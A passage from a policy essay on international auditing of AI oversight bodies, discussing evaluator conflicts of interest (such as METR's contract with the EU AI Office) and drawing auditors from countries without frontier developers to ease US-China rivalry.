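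Non-profit evaluators have conflicts of interest too. METR has probably examined more frontier models than most governments, but it could hardly audit the EU's AI Office, with which it has a contract. The field is so small that a rule against all previous contact would disqualify nearly everybody who understands the subject. A more realistic rule would require auditors to declare their contracts and bar them from auditing recent clients.

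National rivalry is harder to manage. The United States will not want Chinese officials reading its files on OpenAI or Anthropic, and China will not want American officials reading its files on Chinese developers. Both would more easily accept auditors from countries without a frontier developer, such as Singapore, Canada or Kenya. Those countries' governments have less to gain from stolen secrets, and their citizens have a strong interest in the result because they use models that other countries regulate. These auditors would need training first. Allies can also put pressure on them, so the auditing body should pay them directly and mix nationalities on each team. The audited state could object to an individual auditor for a stated reason, but should not be able to keep objecting until it gets the team it likes.
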